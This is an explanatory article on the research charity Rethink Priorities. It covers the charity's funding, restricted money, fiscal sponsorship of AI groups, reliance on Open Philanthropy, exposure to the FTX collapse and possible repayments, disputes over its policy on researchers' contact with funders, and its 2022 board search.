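# Rethink Priorities: funding, governance and leadership changes

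## What Rethink Priorities is and how its money works

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a US research charity that tries to find out where money and effort do the most good, and passes its findings to foundations, charities and governments that can act on them. It works on animal welfare, global health, artificial intelligence (AI) and the difficult question of how to compare such causes. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018. Much of its work has been for organisations in or near effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide which problems deserve resources first. Older documents give Wildeford's name as Peter Hurford. Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), the charity's tax filing for 2024, also uses that name and lists him as co-chief executive for part of that year.

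RP began as a project of another nonprofit, Rethink Charity, which acted as its fiscal sponsor by providing the legal entity that RP lacked. RP began operating independently in spring 2020, when the Internal Revenue Service granted it tax-exempt status, according to the 2022 audit, Rethink Priorities' *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report*. The 2024 tax return lists 2019 as the year of formation, and the list of filings on Rethink Priorities' *Transparency* page also starts with 2019, so the corporation existed some months before it operated independently.

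Rethink Priorities (RP) is a California nonprofit public benefit corporation and a public charity under federal tax law. Its staff work remotely. In 2023 RP set up a wholly owned British company to employ people in the United Kingdom. In 2024 about half of its spending, $10.3 million of $20.4 million, went to work done outside the United States.

### Departments and clients

Rethink Priorities (2022) described itself in its review of the year as a consultancy, a research institute, a think tank and an incubator for new projects. Each role brings in money differently. RP worked on about 60 pieces of research that year and did roughly a third of them as a consultant, mainly for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

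The Animal Welfare department is the oldest. It studies farmed animals, including species that few other researchers study, such as insects and shrimp, and brings advocacy groups together to agree on strategy. The Global Health and Development department mostly does research that funders request, including nearly all of the 15 projects it completed in 2022. The survey team polls the public, tests messages for other charities and runs a regular survey of the effective altruism movement. A Longtermism department, which focuses on the far future and catastrophes that could cut it short, grew from three people to 19 during 2022, including fellows and temporary contractors. In 2023 RP added a Worldview Investigations team to study questions that cut across departments, such as how much weight a donor should give to a chicken's suffering compared with a person's.

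The AI staff of the Longtermism department became the core of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that RP launched in 2023. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) announced that RP was planning a new AI Strategy team of its own, alongside its four remaining research departments.

In its summary of its 2023 work, RP says that a little over half of its research is not public, either because clients want it confidential or because nobody has had time to prepare it for publication (Rethink Priorities, 2023).

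### Where the income comes from

Most of RP's income comes from contributions, which include both foundation grants and individual gifts. The audits do not separate the two. In 2022, contributions made up $11.5 million of RP's $12.8 million in total revenue. Program fees, which other nonprofits pay RP mainly for research, added $1.2 million. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) shows that by 2024 contributions had risen to $18.0 million and fees to $1.9 million, and that RP earned another $639,000 in bank interest.

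Commissioned work made up a third of RP's research pieces in 2022, but fees were only a tenth of its revenue. Either the commissioned pieces cost less than the rest or grants paid for some of them. The published figures don't show which.

Fee income can also mislead, because RP can count a fee as revenue only when it has delivered the report the client ordered. In 2021 customers paid RP $1.1 million, but its accounts for that year show only $82,000 in fees. RP recorded the remaining $1.02 million as deferred revenue, a liability, because it still owed the work. Most of the jump in fee income from 2021 to 2022 may therefore reflect delivery dates more than new business.

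Contributions follow nearly the opposite rule. RP counts a gift as income as soon as the donor promises it without conditions, even if the money arrives the following year. As a result, RP reported a surplus of $6.6 million in 2023 while its cash fell by $1.4 million. At the end of that year, donors owed it $7.0 million that it had already booked as income.

RP also receives income from the groups it sponsors. They raise their own money, and RP includes the cost of its support staff in their budgets. The audits don't list these charges separately, presumably because most sponsored groups are included in RP's own accounts, so the fee only moves money within the organisation.

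### Restricted and unrestricted money

Donors can restrict a gift to a specific purpose or period, and the charity may have to return the money if it doesn't meet those terms. The charity can spend unrestricted gifts on anything within its mission, such as rent, salaries, or a new idea that no funder has yet agreed to support.

RP received $11.5 million in contributions in 2022, of which $9.4 million was restricted and $2.1 million was unrestricted. Its accounts list the two in separate columns. When RP does the work a restricted gift was meant for, or the gift's restriction period ends, it releases that amount by moving it to the unrestricted column, where it also records the expense. RP began 2022 with $4.5 million in restricted funds, added $9.4 million, released $6.3 million, and ended the year with $7.6 million.

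This is why RP could not treat the $5.0 million surplus it reported for 2022 as spare cash. Of the $10.4 million in net assets at the end of the year, donors had earmarked $2.7 million for AI and related topics, $2.0 million for longtermism and $1.7 million for animal welfare, with smaller sums for insects, surveys and a training camp. RP could spend $2.8 million as it liked, enough for about four months at that year's rate of spending. A year later the unrestricted balance had dropped below $1 million, though the organisation had nearly doubled in size. The balance recovered to $4.7 million by the end of 2024.

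In its fundraising appeals, RP gives two reasons for wanting more unrestricted money. The first is that large funders often cover only part of a department's costs, assuming that RP will find the rest elsewhere. The second is that unrestricted money pays for ideas when it is still hard to persuade funders to support them. RP says that its Moral Weight Project, an attempt to compare how much different species can suffer or flourish, began this way, as did its early research on whether digital systems could be conscious. However, a donor with firm views about causes might well prefer to keep control over how their money is spent.

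Such control is incomplete, because RP could respond to a $10,000 gift for surveys by moving $10,000 of its unrestricted money from surveys to other work, which the gift would then in effect have funded. When a prospective donor raised this in 2023, Rethink Priorities replied that under its plans at the time it would not happen with gifts for animal welfare or longtermist work, but could happen in other areas. It offered to raise an area's budget by the full amount of the gift for any donor who was worried. According to the same discussion, RP does not pass unrestricted funds on to the projects it sponsors, so anyone who wants to support one of them must name it.

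### Fiscal sponsorship

RP began under a sponsor and later became one itself. Its Special Projects programme, launched in July 2022, lets outside groups operate under RP's legal and administrative structure, most visibly in AI safety. For example, a foundation that wanted to support Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour, could give the money to RP and mark it for Apollo's use. RP would hold the funds, employ people for the project, handle recruitment and visas, and pay the bills, while Apollo did the research.

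RP's accounts treat a project as one of RP's own programmes when the donors or the project have given RP "variance power", meaning legal ownership of the money and the final say over its use. Every dollar the project raises or spends then counts as RP's revenue or expense. At the end of 2024, RP held $1.9 million for Apollo and $1.4 million for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI development. With six other projects, the total was $6.6 million, well over half of RP's restricted funds.

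Sponsored projects therefore increase the totals in RP's tax filings. For 2024 Rethink Priorities reported Special Projects as its largest programme, at $9.7 million out of $15.9 million in programme spending. About a third of the Special Projects spending was a single grant of $3.1 million to Epoch Artificial Intelligence, a charity with its own tax number. The grant looks like the transfer of a sponsored project's funds to its new legal entity. The pay table also includes people who work on sponsored projects. The two highest-paid people listed are Epoch's associate director, whose pay included a signing bonus, and Apollo's head of AI governance. Both received more than Davis, who runs RP.

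RP's own wealth is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. The 2024 audit lists $12.4 million as available for general spending within a year, excluding the sponsored projects' money. But RP already owed $3.9 million, mostly in grants it had yet to pay, and $3.8 million of what remained was tied to particular research areas.

### Growth, and why the figures do not line up

The table shows the audited totals alongside RP's own forecasts and budgets. Public audits and tax returns end with 2024, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 come from RP alone.

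| Year | Revenue | Spending | Permanent staff at year end | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.7 million | $2.0 million | – | Audited |
| 2022 | $12.8 million | $7.7 million | 58 | Audited; staff from RP's review |
| 2023 | $20.9 million | $14.3 million | – | Audited, with sponsored projects |
| 2023 | about $11.7 million | about $11.4 million | 72 | RP's forecast, without sponsored projects |
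| 2024 | $20.6 million | $20.4 million | – | Audited, with sponsored projects |
| 2025 | – | $5.75 million | – | RP's estimate of core spending, without sponsored projects or IAPS |
| 2026 | $9.3 million sought | $7.5 million | – | RP's no-growth core budget, without sponsored projects or IAPS |

The audited rows are fairly reliable. The 2024 tax return gives the same totals as the audit, and ProPublica's *Rethink Priorities* page, which draws on the tax filings, matches the audited figures for 2023. These matches provide little independent confirmation, since the same accounting firm audits RP and prepared its 2024 return. However, a five-year schedule in that return puts 2023 contributions at $16.9 million, $2.1 million below the audited figure. The difference equals the amount RP returned to contributors in 2023 and 2024.

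The two rows for 2023 need more explaining. RP expected to spend $11.4 million on its own work and said that the groups it supported had spent another $5.1 million. That adds up to $16.5 million, but the audited total was $14.3 million. Part of the gap is probably because some of the supported groups' costs were not in RP's accounts, as would be the case where RP had no variance power. Impala's *Rethink Priorities* page, which reproduces programme descriptions from the 2023 tax return, lists $3.4 million for the Special Projects programme, although the description beside that figure repeats the $5.1 million. Using $3.4 million instead brings the total to $14.8 million, which is reasonably close to the audited figure given that the $11.4 million was a forecast.

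Total spending rose by $6 million in 2024, but practically all of the increase came from the sponsored groups, including the grant to Epoch. Excluding Special Projects, spending was about $10.9 million in 2023 and $10.7 million in 2024.

RP's research core appears to have stayed fairly steady in size, although the spending column shows a fall of about half between 2023 and 2025. The $11.4 million for 2023 included AI work, which took 23% of RP's resources, or about $2.6 million. The later figures leave out IAPS, which had taken over most of that work. Another 10% in 2023 went to a team working on existential security, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end civilisation, and RP moved that team's staff out of its core departments as well. Without the AI and existential security work, the 2023 figure falls to about $7.6 million, almost exactly the core budget for 2026. The comparison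 is rough because RP spread the cost of its operations staff across all areas when it calculated the percentages.

The estimate of $5.75 million for 2025 is even narrower, omitting RP's fundraisers, the staff who run Special Projects and a new team that works across departments. The increase to $7.5 million in 2026 therefore doesn't indicate expansion, and RP describes the 2026 budget as assuming no growth.

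RP presents the $9.3 million as the amount it could put to good use in 2026. It is also the exact sum of what the research departments and central operations say they could still raise by the end of that year, including $2.2 million for animal welfare and $2 million for Worldview Investigations, so it seems more like a fundraising target than a larger budget. RP's targets usually include money to hold in reserve. RP assumed 18 months of reserves for every department in its 2022 appeal and 12 months in its 2023 appeal. It can therefore report a large "funding gap" even when it has no trouble paying its staff.

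## Open Philanthropy's money and the search for other donors

Open Philanthropy, RP's largest funder, has supported it since its second year. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that studies where donations could do the most good and advises donors on which grants to make, mainly Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of those grants. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to reflect that it had begun working with many other donors.

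### The grants

The earliest award in the table below dates from March 2019, when RP was still a project of Rethink Charity. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities — Farm Animal Welfare Research* lists it as $200,000 over two years.

Open Philanthropy often wanted the research for its own use. In 2021 it supported research on the moral weight of different species, hoping the results would help it choose between causes, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research*. A month later it hired RP to study fields it was thinking of entering. Some entries in the table come from Longterm Wiki, a database that reproduces the funder's descriptions, as in *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*.

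| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | $200,000 | Farm animal welfare research | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2020 | $910,000 | Farm animal welfare research, including public opinion | Good Ventures |
| March 2021 | $315,500 | Which beings matter morally, and how much | Good Ventures |
| April 2021 | $418,500 | Contract for research on possible new causes | Good Ventures |
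| Probably July 2021 | $612,185 | Contract for research on AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2021 | $2,000,000 | Farm animal welfare research | Good Ventures |
| March 2022 | $2,728,319 | AI governance research | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2022 | $120,000 | A research assistant and research expenses | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2022 | $468,004 | Welfare and sentience of poorly understood species | Good Ventures |
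| After March 2022 | $154,801 | AI governance, especially hardware security | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2023 | $268,684 | A wider network of animal welfare scientists | Longterm Wiki |
| November 2023 | $670,000 | General support and global health research | Longterm Wiki |
| January 2024 | $2,100,000 | RP's research programmes and IAPS | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2024 | $3,253,550 | Farm animal welfare research | Open Philanthropy |
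| April 2024 | $88,240 | Tests of effective altruism branding | Longterm Wiki |
| Undated | $115,887 | Surveys on how people use language models | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2025 | up to $1,500,000 | Global health team, over three years | Good Ventures |

Three smaller grants paid for events: $40,000 for a 2022 workshop on measuring animal welfare, $42,054 for a conference on fish and $19,354 for a global health strategy meeting. The awards total about $16.0 million, of which $7.5 million came from Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme.

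The list is incomplete. Open Philanthropy's descriptions mention an award from December 2022 that the table lacks, and tax filings show three more large payments from Good Ventures. One was $1.96 million for Epoch, which RP sponsored. The other two, worth $2.4 million, were for IAPS.

### How large the share could be

Grantable's *Rethink Priorities* page, compiled from other organisations' tax filings, lists $42.5 million in grants to RP from 22 grantmakers between 2020 and 2024. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $21.0 million and Good Ventures gave $6.9 million, about 16% of the total. Together they gave about 66%.

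The range is so wide because the Silicon Valley foundation runs donor-advised funds. A donor pays money into an account there, takes the tax deduction and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The foundation legally owns the money, so its tax return lists the foundation as the giver and doesn't show who recommended the grant. The stated purpose of its latest gifts to RP is only "Sciences". RP's published version of its own 2024 return leaves out the schedule of contributors, so it doesn't identify the donors either.

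Much of the Silicon Valley money was probably Open Philanthropy's. Good Ventures lists the $2 million animal welfare award of September 2021 on its website, but the compilation shows no payment from Good Ventures to RP before 2023. Open Philanthropy's known awards from 2020 to 2022, excluding the two contracts, total $6.6 million. The Silicon Valley foundation gave RP about $6.0 million in those years, far more than any other grantmaker in the compilation.

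The same thing seems to have happened with the animal welfare award of January 2024. Of its $3.25 million, $180,000 matches a payment from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund for insect welfare policy, and $53,550 probably matches one from Good Ventures for an economics conference. The other $3.0 million does not appear under either name in the 2024 filings. Some of it may have arrived in 2025, but the rest must have come through another channel.

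The share could even exceed 66%, because the National Philanthropic Trust, which gave $5.3 million, and Vanguard Charitable, which gave $1.1 million, also run donor-advised funds. If all of their money came from the same source, the share would be about 81%. That is very unlikely, because thousands of unrelated donors use such funds.

Sponsored projects also distort the figures. Nearly two-thirds of the $6.9 million from Good Ventures was solely for Epoch or IAPS, and only IAPS was part of RP at the time. Measuring how much RP's own researchers depend on Open Philanthropy would require removing the sponsored projects' money from both the grants and the total, but it isn't clear which project each donor-advised grant was for.

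The $42.5 million is also too small a base. RP's 2022 and 2024 audits together show $54.1 million in contributions for 2021 to 2024 alone, plus $4.9 million in fees. The compilation leaves out direct gifts from individuals and payments for research contracts.

Open Philanthropy's known awards to RP from 2021 to 2024, including the Epoch and IAPS grants, total about $17.8 million, or 30% of RP's $60.0 million revenue in those years. This is a better lower limit, and the true figure is higher by at least the missing December 2022 award.

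Wildeford gave a more direct figure in the discussion below a fundraising appeal (Rethink Priorities, 2023). He put the largest client's share of RP's income at about 47% in 2023 and expected 40% to 60% in 2024. He did not name the client, but RP called Open Philanthropy its largest funder in a summary of its 2023 work. If he meant income for RP's own work, which RP forecast at $11.7 million, the client paid about $5.5 million. Good Ventures' only recorded payment that year was the one for Epoch, so almost all of the $5.5 million would have come through donor-advised funds or contracts. A share of nearly half of RP's own income therefore fits the evidence much better than 16%.

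### Other donors and clients

The next largest funder in the compilation is Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that has housed several effective altruism organisations. It gave $4.6 million in nine grants. Rethink Charity, RP's former sponsor, transferred $1.3 million to RP. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave $1.0 million, including $276,000 in 2023 for RP's AI and existential security teams. Smaller donors often had a particular interest. The Tipping Point Private Foundation, for example, gave $50,000 in 2024 for invertebrate research.

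The technology investor Jaan Tallinn gave $166,000 to the Worldview Investigations team in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record. Wildeford said in 2023 that individual donors covered more than 90% of the cost of the worldview and survey departments, which together spent $2.1 million that year. He did not say how many donors there were, and a few rich ones could account for most of the money.

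The global health team completed 12 commissioned projects in 2025, and Rethink Priorities named several of the clients. The Gates Foundation commissioned two projects, one on the benefits of educating adolescent girls and one on wider access to credit in East Africa. The Packard Foundation commissioned research on how people in parts of Africa obtain reproductive health products. The Nature Conservancy's Alaska office asked for a way to rank climate projects. Open Philanthropy also remained a client.

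These commissions make RP less reliant on a single funder but do little to help it choose its own research questions. The global health team spent only 5% to 10% of its time on independent research in 2025, partly because client demand was so high, and hoped to reach 20% in 2026.

### Wildeford's appeal in 2023

In November 2023, Wildeford asked readers of the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, for at least $110,000 in gifts of less than $100,000 each. RP had already raised about $25,000 of that. He called the appeal personal and described it as a fight for RP's survival as an intellectually independent organisation.

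The sum was small compared with a budget of $11.4 million, but Wildeford argued that it would decide which work RP did and how much of it the public saw. Without more money, RP might have to drop the EA Survey, its survey of the effective altruism movement, do more confidential work for clients and pursue fewer of its own ideas. Another $1,000 to $10,000 per report would let RP publish finished research that clients were happy to release but had not paid it to prepare for publication.

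He blamed the hard year partly on the loss of FTX money and partly on other funders cutting back. Open Philanthropy had announced that it would spend less on global health and wellbeing than it had expected, and RP was preparing for possible cuts to its animal welfare grants.

Most of the appeal tried to explain why a charity with rich funders still had funding gaps. According to the appeal, funders sometimes disagreed with RP about what was valuable, or would not pay for an idea until it had matured. Some projects fell outside every grant evaluator's remit. Wildeford also argued that RP's work was often a public good, useful to many groups but not useful enough to any one of them for that group to pay the whole cost. Funders expected an organisation of RP's size to raise some of its money from individuals, and US tax rules for public charities favour a broad base of donors.

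He said important work had lacked institutional support, including research on invertebrate sentience and moral weights, half of the EA Survey, and RP's surveys on AI and on the public's reaction to FTX. He also listed the CURVE sequence, a series of articles on how risk and uncertainty should affect the choice between causes.

The appeal's claim about moral weights was too strong. Open Philanthropy had awarded $315,500 for that subject in 2021. A prospective donor noticed this and quoted Davis as saying that Open Philanthropy had paid for about half of the moral weight work and about a tenth of the CURVE sequence. The appeal was more accurate about when the funding came. For instance, RP's early work on invertebrates came before Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant for research on poorly understood species.

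One of the projects in the appeal also fits this account. Wildeford asked for $40,000 to $100,000 to test how the public responds to labels such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk". Five months later Open Philanthropy awarded $88,240 for almost the same work, and Manifold for Charity gave $26,760 in the same year. Large funders were willing to pay for at least some of this work once RP set out a plan.

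One reader suggested lower salaries for new staff, since RP seemed to pay well and have little trouble hiring. Wildeford said an additional researcher cost a total of about $174,000 a year, including $87,000 in salary. The average research output in 2023 had also cost about $87,000, but he warned against judging RP by that number because presenting findings to decision-makers increases both a report's cost and its effect.

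### Advising the funder that pays

RP has benefited from depending on Open Philanthropy. Two- or three-year grants let it hire permanent staff, and repeat commissions put its research in front of a funder that can act on it. By late 2023 the global health team had written more than 40 reports for Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. One of Open Philanthropy's farm animal officers said publicly that the moral weight research had made her worry about insects, which she had previously thought had no feelings.

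RP advises Open Philanthropy on how to divide its money among causes, and RP has departments working on several of those causes. RP could lose a grant if it finds that a field deserves less. The prospective donor who had asked about moral weights raised the concern that RP might publish only what Open Philanthropy was happy with.

Wildeford replied that no client had a contractual veto over RP's conclusions, although RP had to respect confidentiality. He knew of no case in which a client had objected to something RP wanted to publish, and said RP had often turned down clients who only wanted their existing beliefs confirmed. He also said some version of RP would survive the loss of its largest client. A former member of the global health team said they had never felt pushed toward an answer, but were less sure about bias in which questions clients chose to ask.

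Another former researcher, Saulius, described a different experience. Open Philanthropy had asked for his opinion on a grant for wild animal welfare, which concerns the suffering of animals in nature. He recommended the grant by email but added that he did not find the field very promising and that it should not employ many researchers. Open Philanthropy was a main funder of RP's work in that field. He said that when RP later asked him to resign, it gave this email as one of the reasons. He clarified that it was not the main reason and that he had already told RP he would leave within three months.

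Davis denied that the email or the disagreement had caused the resignation. He also said that Open Philanthropy had nothing to do with RP's refusal to publish Saulius's articles on the subject under its own name. RP had encouraged Saulius to publish them himself, and Saulius confirmed that it had let him write them during working hours. But Davis defended the policy behind the dispute, saying he wanted RP's leaders to know beforehand if a researcher planned to tell a funder something that implied it should cut a department's funding. On some matters, he also wanted RP to present a single position to its most important donors.

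Saulius replied that the policy discouraged only criticism. He could have praised wild animal research to Open Philanthropy without asking anyone, but criticising it meant an awkward conversation with senior managers. Researchers would tend to avoid that conversation, so funders would hear too much good news. Oliver Habryka, who runs the much smaller organisation Lightcone Infrastructure and sometimes acts as a funder, called the policy "a very substantial tax on sharing information with funders". Wildeford said that an organisation of about 70 people needed rules that made no sense for one of seven. Habryka disagreed, because he thought restricting what staff may say does more harm in a larger organisation.

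Another commenter proposed that RP publish the policy and let researchers attach their own views to official replies. This would address the main problem, which is that a funder cannot account for a filter it doesn't know about.

The discussion contains no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked RP to change a finding. Davis said that funders had no influence on RP's research comparing causes, and that as far as he knew Open Philanthropy had not adopted RP's approach in its major work on the subject. Saulius said that most of his research at RP had no bearing on its funding. But the pressure he described came from RP's own managers, and a contract that gives the client no veto does not protect against that.

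### When support moves, and what RP holds in reserve

In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Rethink Priorities told donors that autumn that Open Philanthropy had paid for most of its work in those areas over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund, another grantmaker, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but no one had made a similar commitment for shrimp or wild animals. RP sought $920,000 to keep its nine-person animal team together and funded for at least a year.

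Some of that work received other funding. RP later expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates through the end of 2026, all from gifts designated for that purpose. It did not plan to add unrestricted money, partly because several important donors of unrestricted money preferred that it didn't.

Open Philanthropy has tied some of its support for RP's global health team to RP's success with other donors. Through 2027 it matches unrestricted gifts to the team dollar for dollar, up to $400,000. By late 2025 RP had raised about $100,000 in qualifying gifts and had pledges for another $150,000. It aims to raise at least $150,000 more in 2026, which would complete the match. The match is probably part of the 2025 grant of up to $1.5 million. At its maximum, that grant would average $500,000 a year, just under half of the team's budget.

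The part of Coefficient Giving that made the 2025 grant planned to expand in 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *Going Bigger*, 2026), and research on giving is one of its four main areas. Good Ventures is also increasing its overall spending. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced money for programmes that GiveWell recommends, so RP would benefit only indirectly, for example if GiveWell commissioned more research from it.

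RP aims to hold at least 12 months of funding in every area, which matches its funders' usual yearly grant cycle. It also wants about three months of unrestricted money across the organisation, but says its main institutional funders typically provide none. For example, the $2.1 million award of January 2024 was titled "General Support", but its description named the programmes it was meant for. Under a separate rule in its audits, RP must keep six months of budgeted expenses in its main bank account so that it can always pay its bills.

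In September 2025 RP's departments and central operations held $4.9 million, enough for about ten months at that year's rate of spending. Global health had enough for nearly 15 months, and Worldview Investigations had enough for between six and seven. Worldview Investigations relies most on individual donors and does much of the work that Wildeford said large funders overlook.

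## The loss of FTX money in 2022 and the search for new board members

For most of 2022, organisations in the effective altruism movement had two very large funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund in late February to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with many customers unable to withdraw their deposits, and the fund collapsed with it.

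### What RP had received

By late July 2022, the fund's public list of grants included $700,000 for RP's longtermist research and projects. RP was one of the larger recipients, since only 41 of the first 262 grants were for $500,000 or more. The grant equaled about 5.5% of RP's 2022 revenue.

Rethink Priorities may well have received more. In its 2022 audit, it disclosed contributions that had come "directly and indirectly" from an unnamed entity in bankruptcy, almost certainly FTX or an affiliate. The indirect money could have come through organisations that the Future Fund paid to make their own grants, such as Longview Philanthropy, which received $15 million for that purpose. The audit gives no amount for either route.

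Linch Zhang, who led RP's General Longtermism team, also helped to give away FTX's money as one of more than 100 "regrantors". The fund gave each regrantor a budget, ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars, for grants of their own choosing. It checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within three days, and paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Zhang described this role as separate from the job at RP.

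### The statement of November 2022

RP's executives and board responded publicly on 23 November in *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* (Wildeford, Davis and colleagues). They described RP as financially and legally stable and planned no layoffs or pay cuts. But the General Longtermism, Special Projects and Surveys teams had based their strategies partly on FTX funding for RP and other groups in the movement. RP paused most further hiring for those teams. It went ahead with a hiring round that Special Projects had already begun, because it needed staff to assess and take on new sponsored projects.

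The signatories also described precautions that RP had taken before the collapse. Its fundraising forecasts treated promised cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than other pledges because their value could change quickly. In August 2022, RP simulated the loss of FTX funds in an internal exercise. The signatories explained that FTX money was a relatively large and important part of RP's funding and that cryptocurrency projects often fail, and they denied having had any inside information.

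A single grant worth 5.5% of revenue hardly seems to justify such an exercise, unless RP had received more than the listed grant or expected more to come. Judging by its accounts, RP mainly lost future income. At the end of 2022 donors owed it only $247,000 in promised contributions, and the accounts show no large write-off for a broken pledge.

Despite the precautions, three teams made plans that depended partly on FTX. The signatories regretted not sharing more of their risk assessments with the rest of the movement. They were reviewing how RP assessed donors, but doubted that any change would have uncovered the misconduct at FTX.

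Much of the discussion below the statement was about its wording. The signatories had condemned any potential fraud at FTX "unequivocally and in the strongest possible terms". Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had received $2 million from the Future Fund, objected that they could not know enough to say this. He argued that fraud can include an employee's honest mistake, or a minor breach by a company that faces contradictory rules. He agreed that the apparent fraud at FTX was probably very bad and deserved condemnation, but wanted RP to be specific. He said that readers who had taken the statement literally would feel deceived if RP later defended an FTX employee whose conduct turned out to be justifiable.

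One commenter replied that the statement condemned only fraud at FTX, whereas Habryka's examples included lying to Nazis to protect Jews. Habryka accepted the distinction but thought it changed little, because nobody yet knew what had happened at FTX. Another commenter said that journalists often quote one sentence from a public statement, so each sentence has to make sense alone. This commenter thought milder wording would have misrepresented how RP's leaders felt. A commenter who had seen a draft said they had had doubts about the phrase "strongest possible terms" and regretted not raising them.

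Habryka was right about what the words literally meant, though probably few readers took them to cover every possible case. His objection also did not address RP's account of its finances, which mattered most to its donors and staff.

### New plans for the longtermism team

The General Longtermism team had to reconsider its plans the most. It had started work in January 2022 to help create "megaprojects", which could reduce the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Few funders could pay for anything on that scale. In a review of the team's first year at Rethink Priorities, Zhang wrote that the appetite for megaprojects had fallen immensely, mainly because of FTX but also because technology shares had lost value.

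The team had collected a few hundred ideas for such projects, cut them to just over 100, and scored each on its impact at scale, tractability, cost, risk of harm and fit with the team's skills. It had finished 13 of 20 planned studies of individual ideas, each taking about ten hours, when FTX collapsed. Zhang still hoped to publish some of the results, but thought the scoring model had become less useful.

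Zhang now favoured smaller projects that would do a lot of good for their cost. The team was also considering whether to stop developing projects altogether and instead study questions that the FTX crash had raised. Some of the shift to smaller projects had begun before the crash, because good small projects had proved much easier to find than good large ones.

The team had spent about $721,000 in its first 11 months. FTX's grant was large enough to cover almost all of its costs, though it may also have supported other longtermist work. Zhang reported that the team had enough money from other sources to last until the end of 2023, which gave it about a year to find a new direction and new donors. Two projects it had helped start, a camp for talented Brazilian students and a career service for experienced professionals, were also looking for funding.

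### Clawbacks and the money RP returned

RP also might have had to repay FTX money it had already spent. US bankruptcy law can let a failed company's estate recover gifts from the previous two years if the company was insolvent when it made them. This can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong, because the test is whether the company got something of similar value in return. The Future Fund had operated for less than nine months, so all of its grants fell within the two years.

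RP disclosed in a note to its 2022 audit that it had consulted its lawyers and that, as of July 2023, its managers and board saw no significant risk of a clawback. They had received no notice of a possible claim from the bankruptcy court, a government agency or their representatives. RP therefore did not adjust its accounts.

The 2024 audit, which the auditors signed in August 2025, no longer mentions the bankruptcy, but it shows that Rethink Priorities repaid contributors $2.1 million, most of it in 2023 and the last $400,000 in 2024. It also puts RP's net assets at the start of 2023 at $8.3 million, whereas the earlier audit put them at $10.4 million at the end of 2022. The difference exactly matches the repayments. RP seems to have retroactively removed contributions that it had counted as income before 2023, equal to a fifth of the net assets it originally reported.

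A repayment to FTX's estate is possible but unproven. It would fit the dates, since RP had booked the money by the end of 2022. The earlier audit would normally have disclosed such a large repayment if RP had agreed to it by July 2023, so RP probably made the decision later. But the total is three times the listed FTX grant, and some or all of it could have been restricted money from other donors. The 2024 audit does not name the recipients or give the reason, and it refers readers to the separate 2023 statements for a full account of that year.

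### What the board does

On 29 November 2022, six days after the leadership statement, Rethink Priorities began a public search for new board members. It said it had planned the search before FTX collapsed. That is plausible because RP's spending had almost quadrupled in a year, and it expected to have about 100 staff and long-term collaborators in 2023, including those on sponsored projects.

The board then had four members:

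- Marcus Davis, RP's co-chief executive
- Ozzie Gooen, president of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which develops tools for forecasting and estimation
- Vicky Bond, president of The Humane League, an animal welfare charity
- Cameron Meyer Shorb, executive director of Wild Animal Initiative, which studies wild animal welfare

Davis therefore sat on the board that evaluated his own performance. The other three members had served since at least 2020, according to tax filings on ProPublica. They all led organisations in or close to RP's fields.

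The board approves the annual budget and sets spending controls for the chief executives. It reviews the yearly audit, evaluates senior managers and gives feedback on their strategic plans. It also checks that RP obeys the law and keeps to its charitable purposes. Staff can contact board members to raise a problem outside the normal chain of command. That could help a researcher in a dispute like the one between Saulius and RP's managers, although Davis, one of those managers, was also on the board.

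RP's bylaws require most board members to be unpaid. Under California law, people whom a public benefit corporation pays for work other than serving as directors, together with their close relatives, may hold no more than 49% of its board seats.

RP wanted to pay up to two directors to work five to ten hours a week, while unpaid directors would give three to ten hours a month. RP argued that many charities choose directors for their skills without checking that they have enough time, and that their boards do a poor job as a result. The paid directors would help the others with administration and take on the most laborious tasks, such as evaluating senior managers. This would give the board more time to investigate problems, but a director who valued the income might find it harder to criticise the executives.

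RP was looking for people with experience in longtermism, new ventures or growing organisations, and also hoped to find lawyers and experts in nonprofit finance. Candidates did not need to live in the United States, though RP wanted a majority who did. It extended the deadline by a week, to 20 January 2023.

### Would a better board have helped?

In the comments on the announcement, a reader, Jason, suggested that organisations should have at least one director, and preferably two or three, who did not work full-time in effective altruism. He thought outsiders would reduce the risk of groupthink in such a close community. He later said this was general advice, and that having three outsiders would suit a board of nine or more better than a board of four.

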